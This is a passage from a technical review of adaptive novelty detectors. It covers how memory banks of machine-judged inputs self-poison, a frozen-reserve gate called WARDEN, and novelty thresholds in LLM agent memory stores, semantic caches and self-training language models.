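| CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 77.7% | 83.0% | 68.4% |

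The detector that never updates is an older one based on Mahalanobis distance. In a separate test, the new starting detector beat it by 1.6 points before any updating, so adaptation accounts for most, but not all, of the gain. The benefit shrank when novel images were rarer. With 200 images per step, ten of them novel, the method beat the older detector by 2.5 points on one outlier set and 9.1 on another.

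These gains came despite many wrong labels. If the threshold flags exactly 5% of familiar images, it wrongly flags about 22 of the 450 in the main experiment. Even if the detector also catches all 50 novel images, 31% of the flagged set is familiar. Doorenbos and colleagues measured how well the detector ranked images but not the purity of its labels, and they followed it for at most ten steps, so their results don't show where the share of familiar images in the flagged set would settle.

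### Where the impurity settles

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the Balachandran preprint that proposed setting thresholds from unlabelled streams, studies detectors that keep a bank of inputs they judged novel. These detectors score each new input partly by its closeness to the bank. They add a fixed fraction of each batch to the bank, choosing the inputs that look most novel. The impurity ρ is the share of inputs in the bank that were actually familiar.

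Suppose the bank holds n entries and a batch adds A more. Some algebra on the counts gives

change in ρ = A/(n + A) × (share of new entries that are wrong − ρ)

If 90 of a bank's 900 entries are wrong and 30 of the next 100 additions are wrong, the share of wrong entries rises by 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.10), from 10% to 12%. It keeps rising as long as the share of wrong entries is higher among the additions than in the bank.

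How dirty the additions are may depend on the bank itself. A familiar input that got in by mistake makes similar familiar inputs look novel, and they are then more likely to get in too. The preprint describes this with a straight line:

q(ρ) = a + bρ

Here q is the expected share of wrong entries among the next additions, a is the share with a clean bank, and b measures how strongly existing mistakes breed new ones. Impurity stops changing when the additions are exactly as dirty as the bank, so a + bρ = ρ, which gives

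resting impurity = a / (1 − b)

| a | b | Resting impurity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 0 | 4.5% |
| 0.045 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.045 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% |

Feedback multiplies the original error rate by 1/(1 − b), which is 2 when b is 0.5 and 20 when b is 0.95. When b reaches 1, the additions stay more impure than the bank until the bank is 100% impure, however small a is. The bank can also become 100% impure with b below 1, if a is at least 1 − b. Balachandran compares b to the reproduction number of an epidemic.

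The slope b also determines how fast the bank approaches its resting point. If the bank has a fixed size and each addition replaces a random entry, the bank moves halfway to its resting point after about 1.4 times its size in additions when b is 0.5, and about 14 times its size when b is 0.95. Strong feedback alone therefore produces a slow decline, which a short test would miss.

If q is S-shaped instead of straight, the bank can have two stable levels of impurity. A temporary disturbance in the stream could push it from the lower level to the higher one, where it would stay after the stream returned to normal. Balachandran proves that this is possible in theory, but the experiments don't test it.

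*Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026) models memory banks of machine-labelled image features in a similar way, but it assumes that additions are always at least as impure as the bank, so impurity can never fall. In practice, it can. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026) filled a classifier's memory entirely with features stored under the wrong class, and the share of correct entries rose steadily as the stream went on because the additions were purer than the bank.

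### Forced mistakes and feedback

Balachandran estimated a and b from 4.3 million additions across the same 96 combinations of network, familiar data and novel data as before. Novel inputs made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the stream and arrived either at random or in bursts. The pooled data gave a = 0.048 and b = 0.947, and the straight line fitted almost perfectly. Slopes for individual combinations ranged from 0.929 to 0.959.

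The pooled slope is weaker evidence of feedback than it appears. When a bank is at its resting point, the share of mistakes among its new entries equals the share already in the bank, whatever causes the mistakes. Readings from banks resting at different levels therefore fall on the line q = ρ, which has a slope of 1. The preprint's appendix fits each novel share separately, and the coefficients look quite different. The last two columns follow from the formula.

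| Novel share | a | b | Resting impurity without feedback | Resting impurity with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 94% | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 51% | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 17% | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 2% | 20% |

At a novel share of 1%, feedback adds only three percentage points, because every batch must contribute to the bank. When novel inputs arrive in bursts, most batches contain none, so a detector that has to add the most novel-looking tenth of each batch adds familiar inputs. Feedback matters most at 5% and 10%, where it turns a bank with a moderate share of wrong entries into one where most entries are wrong.

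The measurements agree with this. In burst streams with a 1% novel share, familiar inputs made up more than 90% of the bank within a few batches, much faster than feedback with a slope of 0.95 could produce. Balachandran says every combination satisfied the condition for complete poisoning, a ≥ 1 − b, but the fitted values for three of the four network families don't satisfy it and give a resting point of 85% to 87%.

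Balachandran also reports that the theory predicted the critical novel share, the lowest share at which resting impurity reaches a half, to within a factor of about three in all 96 combinations. Impurity was highest at 1%, the lowest share tested, so the predicted and measured critical shares both tend to be 1%, and their agreement is weak evidence for the theory.

### How much detection the poisoned bank lost

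The preprint's abstract says detectors with an unprotected bank lost "up to" 0.163 in AUROC, but the body shows that 0.163 is a mean. All losses below are relative to the same detector with no bank, on burst streams with at most 10% novel inputs.

| AUROC loss | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.163 | Mean |
| 0.114 | Mean in a repeat with new random seeds |
| 0.13 | Median run |
| 0.28 | Worst family of networks |
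| 0.41 | Worst single combination, at a 1% novel share |
| Over 0.9 | Worst individual runs |

All 96 combinations did worse when 1% of inputs were novel and arrived in bursts. Adding less from each batch reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. On a subset of 12 combinations, the mean loss was 0.08 when the detector added 5% of each batch and 0.37 when it added half.

The original threshold was still in place but did not reveal the problem. The detector flagged almost nothing, so the false alarm rate fell towards zero.

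A bank of inputs judged familiar did much less harm, with a mean loss of 0.026 and a median loss of 0.002. Most traffic is familiar, so the most familiar-looking inputs in a batch are rarely novel, and *a* is small.

Self-poisoning also depends on whether an addition raises or lowers the novelty scores of similar inputs. Adding a familiar input to a bank of novel examples makes similar inputs look more novel, so the detector is more likely to repeat the mistake. A gated learner often has the opposite effect, since it adds flagged inputs to what counts as familiar. incDFM does this between batches. If it recruits an unusual but familiar image, similar images score lower in the next batch, and the mistake tends to correct itself. Within a batch, however, each recruit makes similar images more likely to be recruited, so mistakes can multiply until the batch ends.

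The same level of impurity affects some detectors much more than others. Doorenbos and colleagues' method improved with perhaps a third of its flagged set wrong. *When More References Hurt* (2026) tested a steel-defect detector that compares image patches with a bank of 51,200 defect-free ones, but replacing only 256 of them, or 0.5%, with defective patches cut the area under the precision–recall curve by 26%, from 0.103 to 0.076. When the score depends on the nearest entries, a single defective patch is enough to make similar defects look normal.

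Even a clean bank can make the threshold inaccurate as it grows. *TINS* (2026) describes a detector that scores familiarity by dividing an input's similarity to familiar classes by its total similarity to those classes and every stored novel concept. Each added concept enlarges the denominator, so familiar inputs score lower and false alarms rise. If the familiar classes contribute 10 to the total and each stored concept contributes 0.01, the score is 0.5 with 1,000 concepts and 0.33 with 2,000.

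### Evidence the bank cannot influence

Balachandran's remedy, a method called WARDEN, changes how inputs get into the bank. It never compares a candidate with the bank. Instead it uses a frozen scorer and a frozen reserve, a set of known familiar inputs (1,500 in the preprint's example) kept out of the reference. It processes each batch as follows:

1. It computes each input's conformal p-value against the reserve.
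2. It converts the p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 for familiar inputs. The formula is e = 0.1 × p^(−0.9), so a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.19 and a p-value of 0.006 gives 10.
3. It sorts the e-values and adds the k highest to the bank, where k is the largest number for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(δk). K is the batch size, 64 here, and δ is 0.10, the intended limit on the share of wrong additions.

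Since k can't exceed 64, an input needs an e-value of at least 10 to get in. This fixed threshold corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006, so at most seven of the 1,500 reserve inputs may score as high as the candidate.

The bar breaks the feedback loop because neither the scorer nor the reserve changes when the bank does. A familiar input has the same small chance of clearing the bar whether the bank is clean or full of mistakes. After allowing for an unlucky reserve, Balachandran bounds this chance at about 1%, which limits wrong additions to an average of 0.62 per batch. An attacker who knows the code and the reserve can't raise that limit, because it depends only on how familiar inputs score.

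Limiting the average share of wrong additions per batch does not prevent errors from building up in the bank. Suppose no novel inputs arrive for 1,000 batches, and the detector adds one familiar input in about one batch out of ten and nothing in the rest. The share of wrong additions is 100% in the batches with an addition and counts as 0% in the others, so it averages 10% and meets a 10% target. The bank still ends up with about 100 entries, all wrong, because the empty batches lower the average without adding any correct entries.

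The fixed threshold limits the number of wrong entries, so impurity depends on how many correct ones arrive. If a batch adds six inputs on average, the limit of 0.62 wrong entries keeps impurity near 10%. If it adds one, the same limit allows 62%. A gate whose model has already learned most new classes would be closer to the second case.

In the main experiments, impurity under WARDEN never exceeded 0.111, compared with over 0.9 for the unprotected bank, partly because the rule adds very few inputs. With a reserve of 1,500, the largest possible e-value is about 72, so under step 3 a batch adds either at least nine inputs or none, and one wrong entry in nine gives an impurity of 0.111. At a novel share of 1% in random order, a batch of 64 contains fewer than one novel input on average, so the bank would stay almost empty.

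Balachandran also simulated an attacker who moved novel inputs towards the nearest familiar ones. Impurity and false alarms didn't rise, but WARDEN's detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. The frozen reserve keeps these inputs from corrupting the bank but doesn't help detect them.

### What adaptation gained

WARDEN ranks inputs by the frozen score, so by design its AUROC equals that of the detector with no bank. The bank only gives WARDEN a second way to flag an input, and it did not raise the median detection rate. WARDEN splits its false alarm budget between the two ways. At a 10% budget, its median detection rate was 11 percentage points below that of a detector that used the whole budget for the frozen score. The comparison slightly favors the simpler detector, whose false alarm rate exceeded 10% in 44% of runs.

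Adding thousands of truly familiar inputs to the bank of familiar examples changed AUROC by less than 0.005, and a bank of novel examples lowered it even when every entry was truly novel. Balachandran concludes that adaptation is the wrong way to improve ranking on the preprint's rescaled features.

That conflicts with the gains Doorenbos and colleagues found. Their method trains a new network, which could explain some of the difference, but a simpler method in their comparison, which only subtracts one Mahalanobis distance from another on fixed features, still beat the non-updating detector by more than 8 points on CIFAR-10. Their results for AdaODD, which keeps a bank of its own confident decisions, fit Balachandran's better, because the search for its best settings gave the unlabelled images little weight. In their tests, novel images arrived at random and made up at least 5% of the stream,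 so the flagged set always contained some of them. Burst streams with 1% novelty offer much less to learn from.

### An earlier bound for a moving average

Balachandran presents WARDEN as an extension of Kloft and Laskov's work on attack detection in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010; journal version 2012). Their detector flags a web request that lies more than a radius r from the average of recent accepted requests. Each accepted request updates the average, so an attacker can send requests just inside the radius, always in the same direction, until the average has moved far enough for the real attack to pass.

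How hard it is for an attacker to move the detector's average depends on how many past requests the detector keeps. If it starts with n requests and keeps everything, the attacker needs at least 1.7n requests to move the average by one radius and 147n to move it by five. If it keeps only the last n, moving the average by five radii takes 5n attack requests. On real web traffic, with a memory of 250 requests, attackers needed to replace at most 35% of those requests. A short memory helps the detector follow real changes in traffic but also makes it easier for an attacker to move the average.

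Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic, ν, gives a much stronger bound. Harmless requests keep pulling the average back, and the expected displacement never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν)

radii, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can move the average by about 0.05 radii. This is the resting point a/(1 − b) again, with both a and b equal to ν. An attack request lands one radius beyond the current average, so it contributes a fixed push plus whatever displacement already exists.

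The bound first assumes that the detector accepts every harmless request, which stops being true once the average moves. Kloft and Laskov therefore cap the false alarm rate. If the rate exceeds the cap, the system restores a safe earlier state and switches off updates. With an attacker sending 5% of the traffic and a 1% cap, the limit rises only to about 0.06 radii. Measuring the false alarm rate requires inputs known to be harmless, like WARDEN's reserve. The analysis also assumes that harmless traffic never changes. If it did, the cap would stop the detector from following it.

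### What a frozen reserve costs a system that learns

WARDEN's guarantee holds for one scorer, and neither its experiments nor those on CDC retrained the model. A gated learner retrains repeatedly, so its reserve inputs have to remain familiar and unused in training, while their scores have to be updated as the model changes.

After retraining, an engineer must pass the reserve through the new network and recompute its scores, which requires storing the raw inputs and not only their features. The same applies to the training examples that the scorer measures distances from, and to every entry in the bank. For example, a classifier in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) stores one raw image per class and passes these images through the changing network at regular intervals. If their predicted classes show that the network has drifted too far, the classifier restores the original settings, refills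 the memory from a fixed set of images and clears its collected statistics, including its running quantiles.

Rescoring preserves the limit on wrong additions, because a familiar input is still equally likely to take any rank among familiar inputs that the new model hasn't trained on. But the high-confidence version of the limit allows a 5% chance that the reserve is unlucky for any one scorer, so one failure across twenty retrained scorers would be unsurprising.

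However, the feedback loop partly returns if the model trains on inputs from the bank, because past admissions then shape the model that scores future inputs. The limit on wrong additions still holds, but a model that learned from wrong entries may become worse at recognising novel inputs. Fewer right entries would then reach the bank, and impurity would rise.

Learning a new class causes a different problem, because the reserve contains no examples of it. Suppose the new class makes up 10% of familiar traffic and the old scorer still puts 60% of its inputs above the bar. About 3.8 inputs per batch of 64 would then enter the bank as novel even though the system has learned their class, which is about six times the limit of 0.62.

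Adding examples of the class to the reserve fixes the false alarms but reduces detection if the scorer stays frozen. To represent the class in proportion, the engineer would add 167 examples to the 1,500. If those examples have the highest scores in the reserve, a novel input must score higher than about 95% of the learned class to enter the bank. Detection recovers only if the scorer learns the class too, and the engineer must then rescore the whole reserve.

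Rios and colleagues take the new reserve examples from the images that incDFM flagged, holding back a small percentage from fitting. These images include no member of the class that the detector missed, and the detector picked them partly because they fitted the new subspace well. Fresh images of the class probably score higher, so a threshold set on the held-back images would flag too many familiar ones. An unbiased sample needs members of the class chosen regardless of their score, which the random checks of passed inputs in the human-label systems provide.

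## An agent's memory store: a threshold that moves as the store fills

Assistants built on language models often keep an external memory, a list of short facts such as "the user prefers morning meetings" that they can search in later conversations. The list keeps growing while the models that read and write it stay the same, so it is a good place to study how a growing reference affects a threshold, separately from the effect of retraining.

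After each exchange, a language model extracts candidate facts. The system then has to add each one, merge it with a stored fact that it refines or corrects, or ignore it. The memory system Mem0 uses a language model to choose for every batch. *SAGE* (Wang, Brahma and Henao, 2026) replaces most of those calls with a novelty gate that scores embeddings and doesn't use the language model's prediction error. Storing a redundant fact as new is a false alarm here, and ignoring a new fact as redundant is a miss.

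### Scoring a fact against the whole store

An embedding model turns each fact into a vector of length 1, so every fact is a point on a sphere. The similarity of two facts is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. SAGE scores a candidate in four steps:

1. Each of the N stored facts contributes exp(κ × its similarity to the candidate).
2. SAGE averages the contributions over all N facts.
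3. It takes the logarithm and divides by κ. The result, s, lies between −1 and 1 and is higher for more familiar facts.
4. The novelty score is ν = (1 − s)/2, so higher means less familiar.

The concentration κ sets how steeply a stored fact's contribution rises as it gets closer to the candidate. It comes from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions. SAGE re-estimates it from the store:

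κ ≈ R(d − R²) / (1 − R²)

where d is the number of dimensions and R, the mean resultant length, is the length of the average of all the stored vectors. R is close to 1 if the facts point the same way and close to 0 if they are scattered. With 384 dimensions, a common size for small embedding models, an R of 0.5 gives a κ of about 256 and an R of 0.6 gives about 360.

Wang and colleagues call this adaptation the key advantage over a threshold on plain similarity, because the score can account for how crowded the candidate's neighbourhood is. At a κ of 256, though, crowding barely affects the score. A stored fact with a similarity of 0.8 contributes about 100 billion times as much as one with a similarity of 0.7, so the score depends almost entirely on the closest fact. Ten stored facts at 0.8 instead of one would raise s by only ln(10)/256, or about 0.009.

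### Duplicates drift up while new facts drift down

If the candidate exactly repeats one stored fact and the other N − 1 are unrelated, that one fact contributes exp(κ) and the rest contribute almost nothing. The average is exp(κ)/N, so

s ≈ 1 − ln(N)/κ

With a κ of 256, the duplicate's s is 0.991 when the store holds ten facts and 0.973 when it holds a thousand. If the stored facts are more tightly clustered and κ is 360, s is 0.981 at a thousand facts. An exact repeat therefore looks slightly more novel as the store fills. The cause is the same as in TINS, where a growing denominator made familiar inputs look less familiar.

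The novelty scores of new facts move the other way, as those of unknown images did when NNO added classes. Suppose the similarities between unrelated facts are normally distributed with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives typical novelty scores for new facts and the threshold at which the agent would ignore 5% of them.

| Stored facts | κ | Exact duplicate | Paraphrase (similarity 0.85) | New fact | Threshold for 5% misses |
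|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 324 | 0.004 | 0.079 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 262 | 0.009 | 0.084 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 256 | 0.013 | 0.088 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

κ falls in the table even though the facts are equally related throughout, because the average of a few vectors is longer than the average of many. The larger change is in the new facts. A threshold fixed at 0.25 would ignore 5% of them when the store holds ten facts and most of them when it holds a thousand.

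### A threshold that falls with density

SAGE lowers its threshold as the store becomes denser. The target is

τ* = 0.025 + 0.25 × exp(−2ρ)

where ρ is the number of stored facts divided by the volume they occupy. To measure the volume, SAGE finds the 16 directions in which the facts vary most and multiplies together their ranges in those directions. It then smooths the threshold, so that each new value is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the target. Candidates go one of three ways:

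- If ν is at least τ + 0.025, SAGE adds the fact.
- If ν lies between τ and τ + 0.025, a language model merges the fact with a stored one.
- If ν is below τ, SAGE ignores the fact.

When the store is empty, the gate adds the first candidate that arrives. The margin of 0.025 determines how many language-model calls the gate makes, since only candidates in the middle band need one.

At the threshold's maximum of 0.275, the gate would ignore any candidate with s above 0.45, which includes those only moderately similar to a stored fact. At the floor of 0.025, s has to exceed 0.95 for the gate to ignore a candidate. When the store holds a thousand facts, the gate ignores a candidate only if its closest match has a similarity above about 0.977, and merges it if that similarity is between 0.927 and 0.977. It would store the paraphrase in the table as a new fact.

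Taken literally, the formula drops the threshold to its floor almost at once. If 100 facts have a range of 0.8 in each of the 16 directions, their volume is 0.8 to the sixteenth power, or 0.028, and ρ is about 3,600. The exponential term is then effectively zero. It keeps even half its value only if the facts have a range of about 1.4 in every direction, which requires pairs of facts with negative similarity along each. With 16 facts or fewer, at least one range is zero and the density is infinite.

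Wang and colleagues plot a threshold that declines gradually, so their code may scale the volume differently or treat small stores as a special case. Smoothing alone would also produce a gradual decline. If the threshold started at 0.275 and the target was always the floor, it would fall to 0.05 after 22 updates, whatever the facts were.

### An assumed direction

Wang and colleagues say they lower the threshold because candidates in a crowded store land close to existing facts, so a fixed threshold would reject too many useful ones. The worked example supports this for new facts. But duplicates move in the opposite direction, and lowering the threshold makes the gate more likely to store them again.

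The rule sets the threshold from how tightly the stored facts are packed, without using the scores of either group. The constants in its formula came from a search over 27 combinations. In the worked example, keeping misses at 5% requires lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.19, but SAGE's formula would lower it to 0.025. At that threshold, the gate would miss almost nothing but would fill the store with paraphrases. How far the threshold should drop depends on how similar real facts are to each other, which the rule assumes and doesn't measure.

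### Results on LoCoMo

Wang and colleagues tested SAGE on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations, each with about 600 turns and 200 questions about what the speakers said. Their main measure is token F1, the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one. SAGE had a higher average F1 than Mem0 with each of seven small open-weight language models, by between 0.03 and 2.4 points.

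With GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, the two were nearly level on F1 (36.7 for SAGE against 36.9), but SAGE did worse when a language model judged the answers. The average score fell from 53.5% to 52.2%, and the score on questions about the order and timing of events fell from 42.7% to 35.4%. The judge's verdicts are only a rough measure of quality on this benchmark, since it accepted 91% of the answers SAGE gave with the smallest DeepSeek model, even though those answers had an F1 of 9.

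The savings are clearer. On GPT-4o-mini, language-model calls for writing to memory fell from 3,217 to 2,297, and the cost of writing fell from $1.24 to $0.36. On the other models where the comparison is fair, calls fell by 4% to 42%. Mem0 was a poor baseline for the smallest Llama model because it returned malformed output for 79% of its calls.

The test of the adaptive threshold compared it with five fixed ones on a fifth of LoCoMo. The table gives F1.

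| Threshold | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 11.7 | 31.2 |
| Fixed at 0.10 | 10.9 | 32.4 |
| Fixed at 0.15 | 10.8 | 27.4 |
| Fixed at 0.20 | 10.5 | 18.2 |
| Fixed at 0.25 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Fixed at 0.30 | 9.8 | 4.8 |

On the larger model, a fixed threshold of 0.10 beat the adaptive one, though it sent 202 candidates to the language model for merging, compared with 74 for the adaptive one. Quality fell sharply at higher thresholds, presumably because the gate was ignoring most new facts. If so, real facts from one conversation are more alike than those in the worked example, where a threshold of 0.20 would ignore few new facts.

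The results with the smaller model provide little information about the threshold, because no threshold could make much difference with almost nothing to store. On the full benchmark, Mem0 made only 104 of a possible 1,696 routing calls with this model, because it extracted facts from so few batches.

The lowest fixed threshold tested was 0.10, four times the adaptive threshold's floor of 0.025, so the results don't show whether the adaptation matters. If the adaptive threshold is usually near 0.025, a threshold fixed at 0.025 should do about as well, and the advantage on the smaller model would come from using a low threshold rather than a moving one.

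### The calibration trap

Wang and colleagues also built a simpler gate that can sit in front of any memory system. It drops candidates whose s is above one fixed threshold and passes the rest on unchanged. They tried it on A-Mem, which makes several language-model calls for every fact it stores.

Setting this threshold from the evaluation data is easy and needs no labels, but a newly deployed system doesn't have that data. Wang and colleagues call this approach the calibration trap. For LoCoMo, it would mean computing s for every candidate and taking the 80th percentile, 0.572, so that the gate skips the best-covered fifth.

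Their remedy is to calibrate on synthetic text. The 80th percentile depended heavily on the kind of text. It was 0.892 for rigid templates, because everything looked redundant, and 0.443 for a broad life story written by a language model, because everything looked new. A diary by one invented person on a narrow range of subjects came closest to LoCoMo. Its percentile was 0.587, 0.572 or 0.543 depending on the temperature, which controls how varied the generated text is. They chose a temperature of 0.7, which gave exactly 0.572.

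The synthetic text therefore reproduces LoCoMo's threshold because it was selected to do so. Without LoCoMo's percentile to aim for, an engineer would have no reason to prefer 0.572 to 0.443 or 0.892. Even the two neighbouring temperatures would have changed the share of LoCoMo candidates skipped from 20% to 15% or 32%. The recipe might carry over to other conversations of the same kind, but it has not been tested on a second benchmark.

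The main gate has a similar problem because its constants came from a grid search on a fifth of LoCoMo, and the headline results cover all of LoCoMo, including that fifth.

A running system can more simply take the percentile from its own recent candidates. That would be ordinary recalibration from unlabelled inputs, with the same limits as CDC. Nobody measured what share of LoCoMo's candidates is redundant.

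In A-Mem, the gate skipped 15.8% to 17.9% of candidates, saving about 1,800 to 2,100 language-model calls per run. The detailed results in *SAGE* show that F1 fell by 1.3 and 1.4 points on two of the four open-weight models, although the paper's introduction reports a change of no more than 0.5%. With GPT-4o-mini, F1 fell by 0.5 points and the judge's score fell by 2 points.

The threshold stayed fixed throughout, so nothing offset the drift of new facts as the store filled. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.572 on s would ignore about 0.5% of new facts when the store holds ten facts, 3% at a hundred and 21% at a thousand. That threshold corresponds to 0.214 on the novelty scale, a level at which SAGE's own answers had collapsed on Qwen2.5-3B. A-Mem embeds longer notes with added keywords and descriptions, so a threshold that suits one system is little guide to what suits the other.

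Changing the embedding model would also make the threshold meaningless. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) compares two embedding models in a cache that reuses old answers for similar questions. Random pairs of questions had an average similarity near 0 under one model and between 0.69 and 0.76 under the other. A threshold of 0.55, sensible for the first model, would have matched almost every pair under the second.

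### Write gates and their error rates

The SAGE experiments report no false alarm rate or miss rate at any store size. Answer scores can't replace these rates, because a missed fact doesn't lower the score if no question is about it, and a stored duplicate may do no harm for months.

Gates that check for duplicates usually use a single fixed threshold. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a store that rejects a new entry if its similarity to an existing one is 0.92 or higher. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) picks its threshold using constructed prompts that mention the same things in different words, which is close to SAGE's use of synthetic text. In *Memory in the Loop* (2026), the similarity between facts about different constraints never exceeded 0.496 in 1,384 comparisons, so a threshold of 0.70 fixed in advance looked safe. One run still stored both "Traveler is vegetarian" and "User is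 vegetarian", whose similarity was below any safe threshold. A larger store would also involve many more comparisons, which would raise the highest similarity that occurs by chance.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, evaluated admission decisions directly. Their gate, A-MAC, adds up five scores, including novelty, which is one minus the highest similarity to any stored fact. They fitted the weights and the threshold to LoCoMo candidates labelled as worth storing or not. On test data, 41.7% of the facts that A-MAC admitted were worth storing, and it admitted 97.2% of those that were. In their threshold experiments, 36% of admitted facts were worth storing when the gate admitted everything, so A-MAC was only modestly selective. Leaving out novelty lowered F1 from 0.583 to 0.555. They pooled the results over all conversations, so the results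 don't show whether performance changes as a store fills.

*Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the ratio of irrelevant to relevant facts from 2:1 to 8:1, which tests the effect of noise, not of store size. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) defines precision and recall for admission but judges whether a fact is correct, not whether it is new. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) finds that the source text supports 77.9% of extracted statements about a user's values and beliefs and 96.2% of the rest. This gap is a reason to set a separate threshold for each category, as Guarrera and colleagues proposed for image classes.

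### Tracking errors from 8 stored facts to 2,048

The clearest measurements of drift come from gates that control reading from memory. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (Chen and Wang, 2026) studies assistants that bring up a stored memory without being asked. At every turn, the gate compares the user's message with the whole store, and the assistant brings up a memory if the best match is close enough. A false alarm occurs when the assistant does this although the store holds nothing relevant. The corresponding error in a write gate is treating a new fact as already covered, which counts as a miss.

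A similarity threshold tuned to a 5% rate of these errors with 8 stored memories had an 87% rate with 2,048. The next table shows four gates that adjust to the store, tested on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. The detection columns show how often the gate retrieved the right memory when the store contained one.

| Gate | Error, 8 memories | Error, 2,048 | Detection, 8 memories | Detection, 2,048 |
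|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold raised by a formula in the store size | 8% | 66% | 86% | 52% |
| Threshold from a fitted tail of the scores | 4% | 21% | 77% | 37% |
| Similarity threshold retuned with labels at each size | 6% | 7% | 71% | 8% |
| Conformal gate | 6% | 4% | 83% | 22% |

The first row is the closest thing to a test of SAGE's approach. That gate, from a deployed memory plugin, also changes its threshold by a formula. The formula correctly raises the similarity threshold as the store grows, which corresponds to lowering a novelty threshold. But it assumes that the highest score arising by chance grows as it would for a bell curve. The scores based on shared words grew much faster, and errors still rose from 8% to 66%.

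The third row shows that even a perfectly placed threshold misses the right memory more often as the store fills, because each query is compared with more memories. To keep the overall error at 5% with N unrelated memories in the store, each comparison can have an error rate of only about 0.051/N, or one in 40,000 for 2,048 memories. If the right memory's score is three standard deviations above the average unrelated one, it passes a 5% threshold 91% of the time in a single comparison. When the threshold is raised to keep the overall error at 5%, it passes 70% of the time with 8 unrelated memories and 15% with 2,048.

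Chen and Wang prove a limit for every possible gate, including a language model that reads the whole store. If the right memory is equally likely to be any of the N stored, the gate's advantage over guessing shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, unless individual memories become easier to tell apart. A write gate should lose less of its advantage, because a restated fact usually resembles its stored version more closely than a question resembles its answer. But the limit also applies to paraphrased facts.

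### Measuring the drift with reference messages

The conformal gate in the last row sets its threshold from up to 199 other messages, each scored by its best match in the same store. It fires if the current message's p-value against those scores is at most 5%. The scores rise as the store grows, so the threshold adjusts without a formula to predict the increase. On LongMemEval, the error rate stayed between 2.6% and 5.9% at every store size.

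The threshold depends heavily on where the reference messages come from. On LoCoMo, every stored memory begins with a speaker's name. References from other conversations lacked those names and scored too low, so the error rate rose to between 8% and 10%. References from the same conversation often had a relevant memory in the store and scored too high, so the error rate fell to between 0.6% and 3.1%. For these references, detection fell from 40% with 8 memories in the store to 3.5% with 256.

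A write gate could use the same idea with little extra computation, because its embedding model is frozen and only the comparisons need repeating. The references would be facts known to be new to the store. Facts from other users would probably score as too novel, for the reason LoCoMo's names show, and the resulting threshold would exclude too many of the user's own new facts. Alternatively, the gate could remove each stored fact in turn and score it against the rest. Chen and Wang do something similar when they replay histories in order, scoring each earlier message without the session it came from. Their gate then fired on 6% to 8% of the messages that opened a session, compared with 57% for the deployed plugin at 2,048 memories.

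However, stored facts are a biased sample of new facts, because the gate admitted only those that scored as novel. This check would therefore understate how often new facts resemble old ones. Randomly checking the facts the gate ignored, as in the human-label systems, would remove this sampling bias. The store also contains the gate's mistakes, and *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports that once most of a store is false, a gate that follows the majority admits the falsehood and rejects the correction.

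Designers of semantic caches have gone further in tracking errors over time. A semantic cache reuses an earlier answer when a new prompt is similar enough to a stored one, so it also has to decide whether the new prompt is already covered. According to *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), a cache with a single fixed threshold either exceeds the allowed error rate or accepts little beyond exact matches. A cache called vCache instead learns separate thresholds for its stored prompts from feedback on whether reuse was correct.

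*MVR-cache* (2026) plots the error rate of such caches as prompts arrive. The rate climbs gradually, then settles below the limit the user set, which means the cache reuses fewer answers than it could. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) finds that vCache made between 19% and 64% of the errors it was allowed, depending on the stream and the limit. On a stream of search queries with a 1% limit, vCache reused answers for 5.4% of prompts, while a newer method that used more of the allowance reused them for 12.3%.

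## Language models that learn from what surprises them: the model as judge of its own unfamiliarity

SAGE and the semantic caches kept their embedding models frozen, so a stored fact's vector never changed. But when a language model trains on what it reads, training changes the same weights that produce its novelty score. *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) describes such a system. It reads a document, flags the passages it predicts badly, generates questions and answers about them, grades its own answers and trains on the result, all without human labels or a second model.

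### Surprisal and the threshold of 1.65

Autolearn's novelty score is a passage's average surprisal (negative log-probability) per token. A score of 2.2 means the model gave the actual tokens a geometric mean probability of about 11%, and a score of 1.25 means about 29%. Choi set the threshold, τ, from the scores of passages the model already predicts well. For Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, τ was 1.65, or about 19% per token.

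The test used 60 short passages about the natural sciences. Twenty restated things the model already gets right, 20 reported real discoveries published after its training data ended, and 20 were fabrications written to look like discoveries, for example by swapping a mechanism or inflating a number.

| Passages | Average score | Flagged | Passed the whole self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1.25 | 0 of 20 | Not needed |
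| New and true | About 2.2 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Fabricated | About 2.2 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 19 |

The gate separated the known passages from the rest without a mistake, but it barely distinguished the discoveries from the fabrications. The standardised difference between those two groups (Cohen's d) was 0.12. If the scores are normally distributed, comparing the scores of a discovery and a fabrication would correctly identify which is which about 53% of the time. Both kinds of passage are new to the model, so a novelty detector isn't at fault for scoring them alike, but any check on truth has to come after the gate.

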